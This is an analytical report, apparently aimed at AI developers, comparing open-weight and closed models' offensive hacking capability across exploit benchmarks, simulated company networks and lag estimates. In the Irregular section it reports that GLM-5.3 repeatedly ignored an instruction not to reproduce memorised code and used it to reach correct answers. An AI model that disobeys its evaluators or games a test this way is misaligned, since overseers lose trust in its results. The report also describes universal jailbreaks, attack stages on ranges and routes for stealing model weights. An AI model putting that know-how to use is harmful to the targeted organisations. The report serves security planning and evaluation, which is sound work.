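After Semgrep's June result attracted attention, its technology chief, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that Mythos's real strength was turning a hunch into a working exploit at scale, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". He said this some weeks before GLM-5.3 came out.

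### What GLM-5.3 claims

Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Fable 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be a large jump from GLM-5.2's 24.4% two months earlier. No one appears to have published an independent ExploitBench run of GLM-5.3.

The comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's improvement. In the notes to the model card, Z.ai describes running GLM-5.3 on this test inside Claude Code but mentions no other model. Its scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match the government institutes' to the decimal, so it probably copied them. If so, Z.ai may have compared GLM-5.3 in one scaffold with older models in another. Scaffolds affect results on this test. GPT-5.5 gained partial control on 20 flaws in Codex, instead of 13. A difference of that size could account for some of GLM-5.3's improvement, but it isn't enough to suggest that the scaffold produced all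 of it.

The model card also gives no count of code executions for GLM-5.3. The model scored 54.4%, just below the 56% possible without ever escaping the sandbox, so its score alone doesn't show whether it ever took over V8.

Z.ai's results on ExploitGym are more informative here because the test checks whether a model can turn a flaw into some form of code execution. Its targets include ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 130 of 869 tasks with the longer of two time limits, up from 39 for GLM-5.2. Fable 5 has 247 successes and GPT-5.6 Sol has 293, but Z.ai does not list them among the models it ran, and noze concludes that their figures came from elsewhere.

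The time limits are also hard to interpret. Z.ai adjusted them for how fast each model usually produces text (115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3). noze takes this to mean that the models had equal token budgets, but the model card's wording suggests that two hours allowed GLM-5.3 nearly three times as many tokens as Kimi K3. If so, it is fairer to compare GLM-5.3's two-hour result (105 tasks) with Kimi K3's six-hour result (70 tasks). GLM-5.3 still leads, but by much less than the 105 to 36 when both had two hours.

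Outside evidence supports the claim that GLM-5.3 can write complete exploits. In Lee's Firefox experiment at Epoch AI, it did so for six releases, and Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion. AI developers should therefore expect attackers to have this help with known flaws in at least some hardened software. The estimate of how far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models on ExploitBench still relies on Z.ai's own measurement.

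### How refusals distort the comparison

A closed model may score badly because it cannot do a task or because it refuses to try. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks.

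An evaluator who counted those refusals as failures would make the closed model look weaker than it is and the lag look shorter. Something similar may have happened in Hacktron's test, where Opus 4.8 ranked below two open-weight models and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Pedhapati and colleagues suspect that the model's guardrails interfered, but say it may also have reasoned itself into rejecting correct findings. Evaluators can reduce this error by counting refusals separately from failures. Lee and Brumley, for instance, searched the records of their runs for standard safety refusals.

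The UK and US institutes avoided the problem by switching off the system-level safeguards on the US models. Their result of 20 out of 41 therefore reflects what those models can do without these safeguards, and an ordinary customer would get less. Z.ai's comparison with Fable 5 probably also reflects capability without safeguards. KrASIA attributes the same two scores, 83.8% on CyberGym and 78.0% on ExploitBench, to Mythos 5, and Pedhapati and colleagues say that Fable blocks anything related to security. A model with those blocks seems unlikely to have scored 78.0% at writing exploits.

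A developer that wants to know how far open-weight models trail the frontier should compare them with closed models whose safeguards are off. Testing with safeguards on shows which model would help an outsider more, and an attacker who cannot get past Opus 4.7's refusals will get more help from GLM-5.2. Some attackers will get past such refusals, however. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test with safeguards on therefore shows the least help an outsider could expect from a closed model.

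Refusals may also have contributed to the real difference in skill, as The Decoder suggests for Kimi K3. A US government adviser accused Moonshot of training that model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain plenty of programming but very few exploits. The accusation is unproven, and nobody has tested the explanation. Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise cyber tasks directly, so even if the explanation is right, closed developers cannot count on refusals to hold back the next open-weight model.

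## Tests on simulated company networks

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or one machine. To steal a closed model's weights, an outsider would probably have to move from that machine to others, collecting passwords and working out the network's layout. Evaluators test this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or testing attacks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged further behind closed models on AISI's ranges than on its narrow tasks. But a month after GLM-5.2's release, Kimi K3 completed a range that no publicly released model had completed before April.

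### What a range adds to separate tasks

On a range, a model has to choose which machine to attack, keep track of passwords it found hours earlier and recognise when a promising line of attack won't work. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute began building its own ranges because public hacking challenges were too simple and unrealistic for evaluating advanced AI systems.

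Small differences in reliability matter much more in a long attack than in a short one. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model completes each step with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attempt. The model then completes the attack with probability *p*³², which is about 72% if it is 99% reliable on each step and about 10% if it is 93% reliable. This is only a rough guide, because real models can retry a failed step and some steps are harder than others. But it helps explain how two models with similar scores on short tasks can get very different results on a simulated network.

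### Progress on "The Last Ones"

AISI's "The Last Ones" is the cyber range with the most published results for open-weight models. It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines divided into four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. This estimate is uncertain, since LLM Wiki's summary of AISI's findings from March 2026 gives about 14 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

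The model starts with access to the network. According to TechInformed, it first explores the network and attacks websites, then steals login details and moves from machine to machine. Later it has to reverse-engineer software, compromise the system that builds and ships the company's programs, and finally copy out data. The later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done much less than half the work.

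GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to that point but then stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. AISI can't tell from these results whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters to defenders because a human attacker could supply a missing skill and let the model continue, but would have to supervise the model constantly if it lost track of the plan.

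According to UK AISI / CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The strongest US models, with their system-level safeguards off, reached step 28.5 on average. Four publicly released closed models had completed the whole attack by then, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

That large gap may come from a fairly small difference in reliability. By the simple formula above, a model that completes one attack in ten is about 93% reliable on each step, and one that completes seven in ten is about 99% reliable. If that is roughly right, an open-weight model could go from occasional to frequent success by making fewer mistakes or getting better at recovering from them, without a whole new set of skills.

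### Two lags from one range

Kimi K3's lag depends on what counts as a match. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed about 15.6 steps on average, according to LLM Wiki. Kimi K3 completed slightly more in July, so by average steps it was about five months behind.

The other method is to compare first completions. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports, based on AISI's announcement, that no publicly released model had completed the range before April. Compared with the restricted Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, Kimi K3 was about three months behind.

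The five-month lag is more reliable than the three-month lag because it uses all ten attempts, while the three-month lag depends on a single success. A model that completes the range only 5% of the time still has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so Kimi K3 may have been lucky. Opus 4.6 may also have been unlucky, since its average was close to Kimi K3's, and the best single run in AISI's study of models released up to February reached 22 of the 32 steps. However, a developer mainly wants to know when a model can complete an attack, and an average can rise a long way before that happens.

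Both comparisons would be misleading if the models had different token limits. In the same study, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and raising the limit to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. A 59% increase on 9.8 steps is about 15.6, which matches LLM Wiki's average for Opus 4.6, so that average almost certainly comes from runs with the same limit as Kimi K3's. Comparing Kimi K3's 17 steps with the 9.8 would wrongly suggest that Kimi K3 was far ahead of Opus 4.6.

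AISI saw no sign of a plateau in performance as it raised the token limit to 100 million, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further than these averages. Extra tokens may not help every open-weight model, since GLM-5.2 stalled well before reaching its limit. AISI also gives its range results less weight than its narrow-task results when estimating the lag, because it has only a few ranges.

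### The Vals test

An open-weight model came much closer to a restricted closed one in the Vals test of November 2026. On the first of the two simulated networks, models had to break in through a public website. On the second, they had to compromise one company's network and use it to get into another's. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) gives these average scores across the two:

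| Model | Type | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol Daybreak | Closed, restricted | 81% |
| DeepSeek (version not given) | Open-weight | 73% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Chinese; K-News does not specify access | 63.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Open-weight | 20% |

Mediafax reports that OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the 31 goals (87%) on the second, harder network, and DeepSeek's achieved 21 (68%). If the overall scores are simple averages of the two networks, OpenAI's model scored about 75% on the first network and DeepSeek's about 78%. This fits Mediafax's remark that DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead in some tests, but it would also mean OpenAI's model did better on the harder network than on the easier one, which is odd. Perhaps 27 and 21 are the results of the best runs, or Vals weights the goals. Neither Mediafax nor K-News says how many runs each model had,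 so the difference of eight percentage points between the overall scores could be partly chance.

The DeepSeek version is also unclear. K-News illustrates its article with a picture labelled "DeepSeek V4", but doesn't name the version in the text. On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2, which did worse than Kimi K3, but in the Vals test, DeepSeek's model got almost twice Kimi K3's score. Vals may have used a newer DeepSeek model, or its networks may test different skills. The result for GLM-5.3 Flash is also weak evidence of how the full GLM-5.3 would do, and neither article mentions the full model.

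The comparison probably leaves out OpenAI's strongest hacking model. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November for selected customers of Daybreak Red, the higher tier of its restricted-access programme. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gives customers general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, while Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. "GPT-6 Sol Daybreak" sounds like a general-purpose model on the lower tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the previous generation's specialised model beat the general one at finding new flaws and writing exploits for them. Neither article mentions a result for GPT-6 Cyber or GPT-6 Astra.

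Refusals may also have kept OpenAI's model from reaching some goals. The previous general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed only 2% of OpenAI's set of sensitive hacking requests on the Blue tier, compared with 95% for the specialised model on Red. GPT-6 Sol can't have refused most of the Vals test, since it scored 81%, but a few refusals at important steps could account for much of the 19 points it missed. The Vals test is decent evidence that an open-weight model can get most of the way through a simulated attack on two companies, but weak evidence that such models are within eight points of the frontier if the frontier includes restricted models.

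### Irregular's attack scenarios

Irregular tests models on three sets of problems: short tasks with a single goal, multistage attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench, and FrontierCyber, which sets goals on real software and hardware. Nobody plants a flaw in the FrontierCyber targets or tells the model where to look. Irregular works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that the company keeps its scenarios private so that models can't train on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking how hard the scenarios are.

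Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a CyScenarioBench scenario, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.2 had often explored the target or managed an early stage of the attack, but never finished a scenario. Kimi K3 was better at keeping track of the attack, reading its tools' output correctly and recovering when an approach failed. Irregular thinks the best closed models still lead open-weight ones mostly in this kind of reliability and efficiency, and less in basic knowledge of hacking. This is consistent with the simple calculation for "The Last Ones".

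Closed models first completed these scenarios in early 2026, so Kimi K3 was roughly four to six months behind by this measure. As with first completions on "The Last Ones", the lag depends only on when each kind of model first succeeded, not on how often it did.

GLM-5.3, released in August, did better still, completing three of 13 scenarios. Those three required it to use a foothold in one application to reach internal services, find other ways through the network and coordinate work on several machines. Help Net Security reports that it wrote and repaired its own scripts and automated the use of remote desktops. Irregular counted a scenario as complete if GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once, so its average success rate can't have been higher than 3/13, or 23%. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists the restricted Claude Mythos 5 at an average of 36.7% in June. If both models faced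 the same scenarios, GLM-5.3 was still behind a closed model that had come out at least two months earlier.

The finding that GLM-5.3 cheated comes from separate tests and does not directly cast doubt on the three scenarios. Irregular had told the model not to output code it remembered from training. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced such code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. An attacker wouldn't care whether the model had remembered a flaw or discovered it, but might care that it ignores instructions, because a model that goes beyond its orders on a live network could expose the operation.

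The gap remained wide on FrontierCyber, where Kimi K3 made some progress but achieved none of the goals. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 14% of the easy goals and GPT-6 Astra achieved 63%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The contrast with CyScenarioBench suggests that open-weight models were much better at following an attack path that somebody had built than at finding their own way into real products.

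### A hardened network with no planted route

"The Last Ones" contains a deliberate path to the goal and is easy to attack in other ways. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has no planted way in and is closer to what a security-conscious company might build. AISI spent five months designing it with help from outside specialists. It simulates the network of a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The goal was to recover a stored form of the password for the main administrator account in the research domain.

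AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three closed models, all with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it had got further than any other model on "The Last Ones" in July. Success on a weakly defended range is therefore a poor guide to success on a hardened one, and the open-weight models had not succeeded reliably even on the weakly defended range.

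But a hardened range may not stay unsolved for long. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra came out only five months after the first models to complete "The Last Ones".

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September, that would be between January and March 2027. I would treat this as an early estimate, because it depends on open-weight models repeating a very large jump on the usual schedule, and AISI had warned against using its lag in this way.

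Zero Energy was also easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. So the results show what the Astra models can do from inside a fairly well-built network, but not that they could have got in.

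### What this means for a well-defended AI company

The biggest omission from AISI's ranges is a security team. Nobody watches for intruders on "The Last Ones", and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy's machines have automated protection, but no person or AI system investigates alerts or shuts the attacker out. A frontier developer should have both people and AI systems doing this, and a long attack gives them many chances to detect the attacker.

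If defenders have a 2% chance of catching the attacker at each of 32 steps, the attacker gets through unnoticed about half the time (0.98³²). If the chance is 10%, the attacker gets through only 3% of the time. These figures assume that detection at each step is independent, which is unrealistic because a careful attacker can avoid the noisiest actions and one missed warning may lead to others. Still, a model that finishes most of its attacks on an unmonitored range could fail nearly all of them against a competent security team. Models have no reason to avoid detection on current ranges, so the results don't show whether they can.

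Ranges are a reasonable test even though they start the attacker inside the network. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would need to obtain initial access and avoid or outpace the defenders. But a stolen password or a dishonest employee can provide that access without any AI. A developer with thousands of employees and contractors can't assume that every account will stay safe, so it needs to know what an attacker could do once inside.

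Some of the developer's suppliers may have networks that resemble "The Last Ones" more closely than the developer's own network does. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. That could be enough to compromise a small contractor. The second Vals network tests whether an attacker can use one company to get into another, and DeepSeek's model achieved about two-thirds of the goals there. Neither result shows that an open-weight model could get from a supplier into a well-defended AI company, but they are a reason to treat suppliers' connections as a likely route into the developer's network.

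Ranges can also underestimate attackers, because the models work alone. AISI says that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results on Zero Energy, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A skilled team can also take over where a model gets stuck, so the average step at which an unaided model stops is a poor estimate of how far the team's attack would get.

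AISI plans to fix the error in Zero Energy and test models from one starting point outside the network and one inside. This should separate the difficulty of getting in from the difficulty of moving around afterwards. A developer that wants to learn how well its own defences would hold would also need to run an open-weight model against a copy of its network while its security team tried to stop the attack.

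## Combined capability scores, and why estimates of the lag differ

Which of two models scores higher often depends on the test. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran two open-weight models on hacking benchmarks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss on CVE-Bench, which uses flawed web applications (50.5% to 42.2%), but lower on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems (40.0% to 49.5%). CAISI published the scores side by side and didn't use them to estimate a lag.

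By May 2026, CAISI was combining its results into one score per model and using the scores to estimate lags in months. Epoch AI does the same with its own index. A combined score gives a single estimate when benchmarks disagree, as CVE-Bench and Cybench do, but that estimate depends on which tests are included and how much weight each one gets.

### From many tests to one number

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. Models take the place of students, and tasks take the place of exam questions. Each model has an ability *A*, each task has a difficulty *D*, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them. On the scale that CAISI uses in its charts, the chance is

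$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D - A)/400}}$$

A statistical fit estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain which models solved which tasks. Because it accounts for how hard each task is, it can also compare models that took different sets of tests.

A lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In CAISI's May assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800. This 460-point lead means GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4-Pro's. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4-Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time.

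On a task that V4-Pro solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.8%. An easy benchmark therefore shows almost no gap between two models that are far apart on harder tasks. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so it would be wrong to call V4-Pro 63% as capable as GPT-5.5.

### CAISI's assessments of V4-Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) found that V4-Pro's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a lag of only about two months.

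Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4-Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. V4-Pro was much further behind on the two tests CAISI describes as held-out, meaning developers should not have been able to train on them. V4-Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63% on the restricted part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. They scored 44% and 60%, respectively, on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language.

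Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months. CAISI fitted the cyber scores separately, so results in mathematics and science did not affect them.

AISI had also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on its narrow tasks. The agreement is good evidence because CAISI used different material, including 285 difficult competition challenges and the exploit-writing test ExploitBench. When the two institutes assessed Kimi K3 together in July, they based its cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error.

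### Objections to the government method

The choice of tests is the most obvious target for criticism, since DeepSeek's selection gave a lag of two months and CAISI's gave eight. CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on results. This answers the charge that it picked tests because V4-Pro did badly on them, but it does not show that they are the right tests for a given purpose.

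CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is mostly unsuited to security planning because it mainly reflects performance in subjects other than hacking. The overall score gives equal weight to five subject areas, so hacking makes up a fifth of it. V4-Pro's hacking result came from one benchmark, and CAISI ran only part of that benchmark and estimated the rest with the statistical model. ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as three mathematics tests combined.

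The formula also treats ability as a single quantity, which doesn't fit the strongest closed models very well. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the competition challenges and Claude Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. A single ability can't easily explain a rough tie on one test and a 16-point gap on the other, so a developer worried about exploits should look at exploit scores rather than the combined score.

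CAISI's margin of error does not cover the choice of tests, which moved the lag by six months. CAISI scores V4-Pro at 800 plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5 was also at about 800, the frontier gained some 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points equal only about two weeks of progress.

CAISI's charts also compare the best American models with the best Chinese ones, not closed models with open ones, so a strong American open-weight model would not shorten the lag they show. Some people will suspect CAISI of favouring American models because it is part of the US Department of Commerce. AISI agrees with CAISI about GLM-5.2, which counts against that suspicion, although the two institutes work together. CAISI also ran the Chinese models with their developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check for mistakes in its setup.

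### Epoch AI's index and the matching rule

Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, also combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to late May 2026, it found an average of four months. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind.

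The matching rule affects the estimated lag more. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better, so an open-weight model with a slightly lower score can qualify. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

The estimated lag for an individual model also depends on which model it is matched with. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). Matching Kimi K2.6 with GPT-5 gives a lag of more than eight months, and matching it with Gemini 3 Pro, which is almost as close in score, gives five months.

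A later estimate, based on different data, put the lag at 4.4 months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, got that figure by fitting curves to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. In Mozilla's fit, time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Epoch AI's averages show no sign of the lag shrinking.

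### Why one model has several lags

V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 each have at least three published lags:

| Open-weight model | Measure | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| V4-Pro | AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4-Pro | CAISI's overall score | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow tasks and CAISI's cyber score | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
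| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they cover different subjects. CAISI used the same general approach for both of its GLM-5.2 scores, but the model was two months closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall. Task length also matters, since AISI found a longer lag on its simulated network than on short problems in the same field.

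The estimated lag also depends heavily on whether developers can see the test in advance. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found open-weight models roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI also thinks open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and suggests that their developers may work harder to raise scores on public ones. It warns that its own average lag may be too short as a result.

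The private tests in that comparison may exaggerate the lag, though. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often use another company's copy of a Chinese model rather than the developer's own service. If that company has set the model up badly, the model scores lower. CAISI reduces this risk by running open-weight models on its own servers. Some public tests are also so easy for current models that they would show a small gap even if nobody had trained on them.

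The lag on private tests is probably the better guide to how well an attacker's model would perform on a frontier developer's private code.

#### Token budgets and elicitation

CAISI gives every model the same token budget but doesn't count all tokens equally. On the agent tasks other than ExploitBench, each token the model writes counts as one. Each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every time it reads a token, new or repeated, another 0.02 is added. A model that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones, and reads 20 million in total because it rereads its own history would therefore use 815,000 weighted tokens. Because of this weighting, CAISI's limit of one million can't be compared directly with AISI's limit of 2.5 million.

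Elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get the best out of a model, can matter as much as the budget. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on any of the three mathematics tests. An evaluator who skipped the prompt would have underestimated GLM-5.2's ability.

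Estimates of the lag can also be too short. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi notes that all of Kimi K3's benchmark scores come from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do on similar tests. He put the model at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six, and expected it to do worse in practice than its benchmark scores suggest.

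Hardware has a similar effect. Mozilla measured the lag using models on hosted services. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top model on Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. An attacker who runs everything privately on one machine therefore has a longer lag than the published averages.

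#### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation can shorten the lag on some subjects but not others, because a model learns most about the subjects its teacher's outputs cover. thezvi thinks Kimi K3 is partly distilled, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at writing exploits.

GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation. The security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had distilled it from closed models, but CAISI found it closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall. Either the suspicion is wrong, or Z.ai found another way to teach the model to hack. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a distilled model will be weak at cyber tasks.

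### When the clock starts and stops

AISI measures the lag up to the open-weight model's release. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 instead counts back from October 2026, although Z.ai had announced the model in August. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind his estimate, which come from a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting back from August would shorten Barry's estimate by about two months and bring it close to AISI's lag for GLM-5.2.

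The lag at release measures how long open-weight developers needed to catch up, while the lag today measures the age of the best capability available to attackers. The lag today grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on a general index when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

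The starting date is harder to choose because a closed model can reach different people at different times. At first, only Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model to selected partners on 7 April 2026, and on 9 June it released Mythos 5 along with the publicly available Fable 5. If an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability on 1 January 2027, the lag would be nearly nine months from the partner release but just under seven from the June release. If Anthropic already had an equally capable version two months before the partner release, the lag from that date would be almost eleven months.

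That longest count should not start from the first internal version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and that the April version was much stronger. Counting from the early version would add months before Anthropic had the April version's capability.

A frontier developer can measure the lag from the internal date of its own models, which outsiders usually don't know. That lag is how much warning the developer has before attackers can download something similar. Raschka uses only the public date and acknowledges that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the frontier includes unreleased models, the actual lags are at least as long as his estimates.

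Even the public release date can mislead, because Fable 5 reportedly blocks security work. An attacker who can't get around those blocks couldn't use the capability until an open-weight model matched Fable 5, however long after its release that happened.

Whether the lag is measured from restricted release or public release matters little when a rival model with the same capability becomes public soon after the restricted release. On AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, only 16 days after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, so the two starting dates for a first completion of that network are close together. They are further apart for writing browser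 exploits, where GPT-5.5 was far behind.

### Why an average does not predict when a jump will be matched

An average lag is a poor guide to how long a closed model will stay ahead of open-weight models. Epoch AI's October 2025 average covers only cases where open models had already caught up. Its 2026 average also includes closed models that are still ahead, but counts only the time they have been ahead so far.

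The catch-ups that did happen also took very different lengths of time. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for a while in 2024. Later that year, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 followed 130 days later, and Raschka gives the same lag. GPT-4 and o1 were both major advances, but o1 took less than a third as long to match, possibly because rivals found it easier to work out how to build a reasoning model.

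Mythos Preview was a jump of this kind. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in closed models' cyber ability, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models stayed *L* months behind the old trend, they would match Mythos Preview *L* + 7 months after April 2026. With *L* between four and seven, that is 11 to 14 months, or between March and June 2027. Using both ends of Epoch AI's interval widens the range to November 2026 through December 2027.

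Scores from after Mythos Preview's release suggest an earlier date. On the same cyber index, GLM-5.3 was five points below Mythos Preview's 165. The highest score among closed models rose from 157 to 171 between March and September 2026, or about 2.3 points a month. An open-weight model improving at that rate from GLM-5.3's score would have matched Mythos Preview in about two months, before the end of 2026.

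The two calculations disagree because the first assumes open-weight models will keep to the old trend and the second assumes they will improve at the closed frontier's recent pace. According to Help Net Security, AISI said in May that it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. The later closed models make the faster trend more likely, but some scores on the index come from only a few tests, and a forecast of two months is too precise to plan around.

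OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and estimates made since then don't measure how long open-weight models will take to match it. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171 on the cyber index in October, 11 points above GLM-5.3. That gap is more than twice the one between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. Mozilla's data ends on 1 September, two days before Astra's release.

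Raschka's December estimate, the most recent, is a lag of 93 days. The index behind it measures general capability, so a developer setting a cyber capability floor should not treat the 93 days as a cyber lag, or as evidence that open-weight models had nearly caught up with Astra. On the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in the same week as Astra. But K3.1 Pro trailed a DeepSeek model by about ten percentage points when Vals tested both on simulated company networks.

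## What users can add to a downloaded model, and what it costs

Most published lags are based on scores from evaluators who ran each model in a fairly plain setup. Someone who holds the weights can let the model try for longer, build better software around it or train it further, and no provider can stop them. If these additions help a lot, published scores understate what a skilled attacker can do with the model, and developers should assume a higher capability floor.

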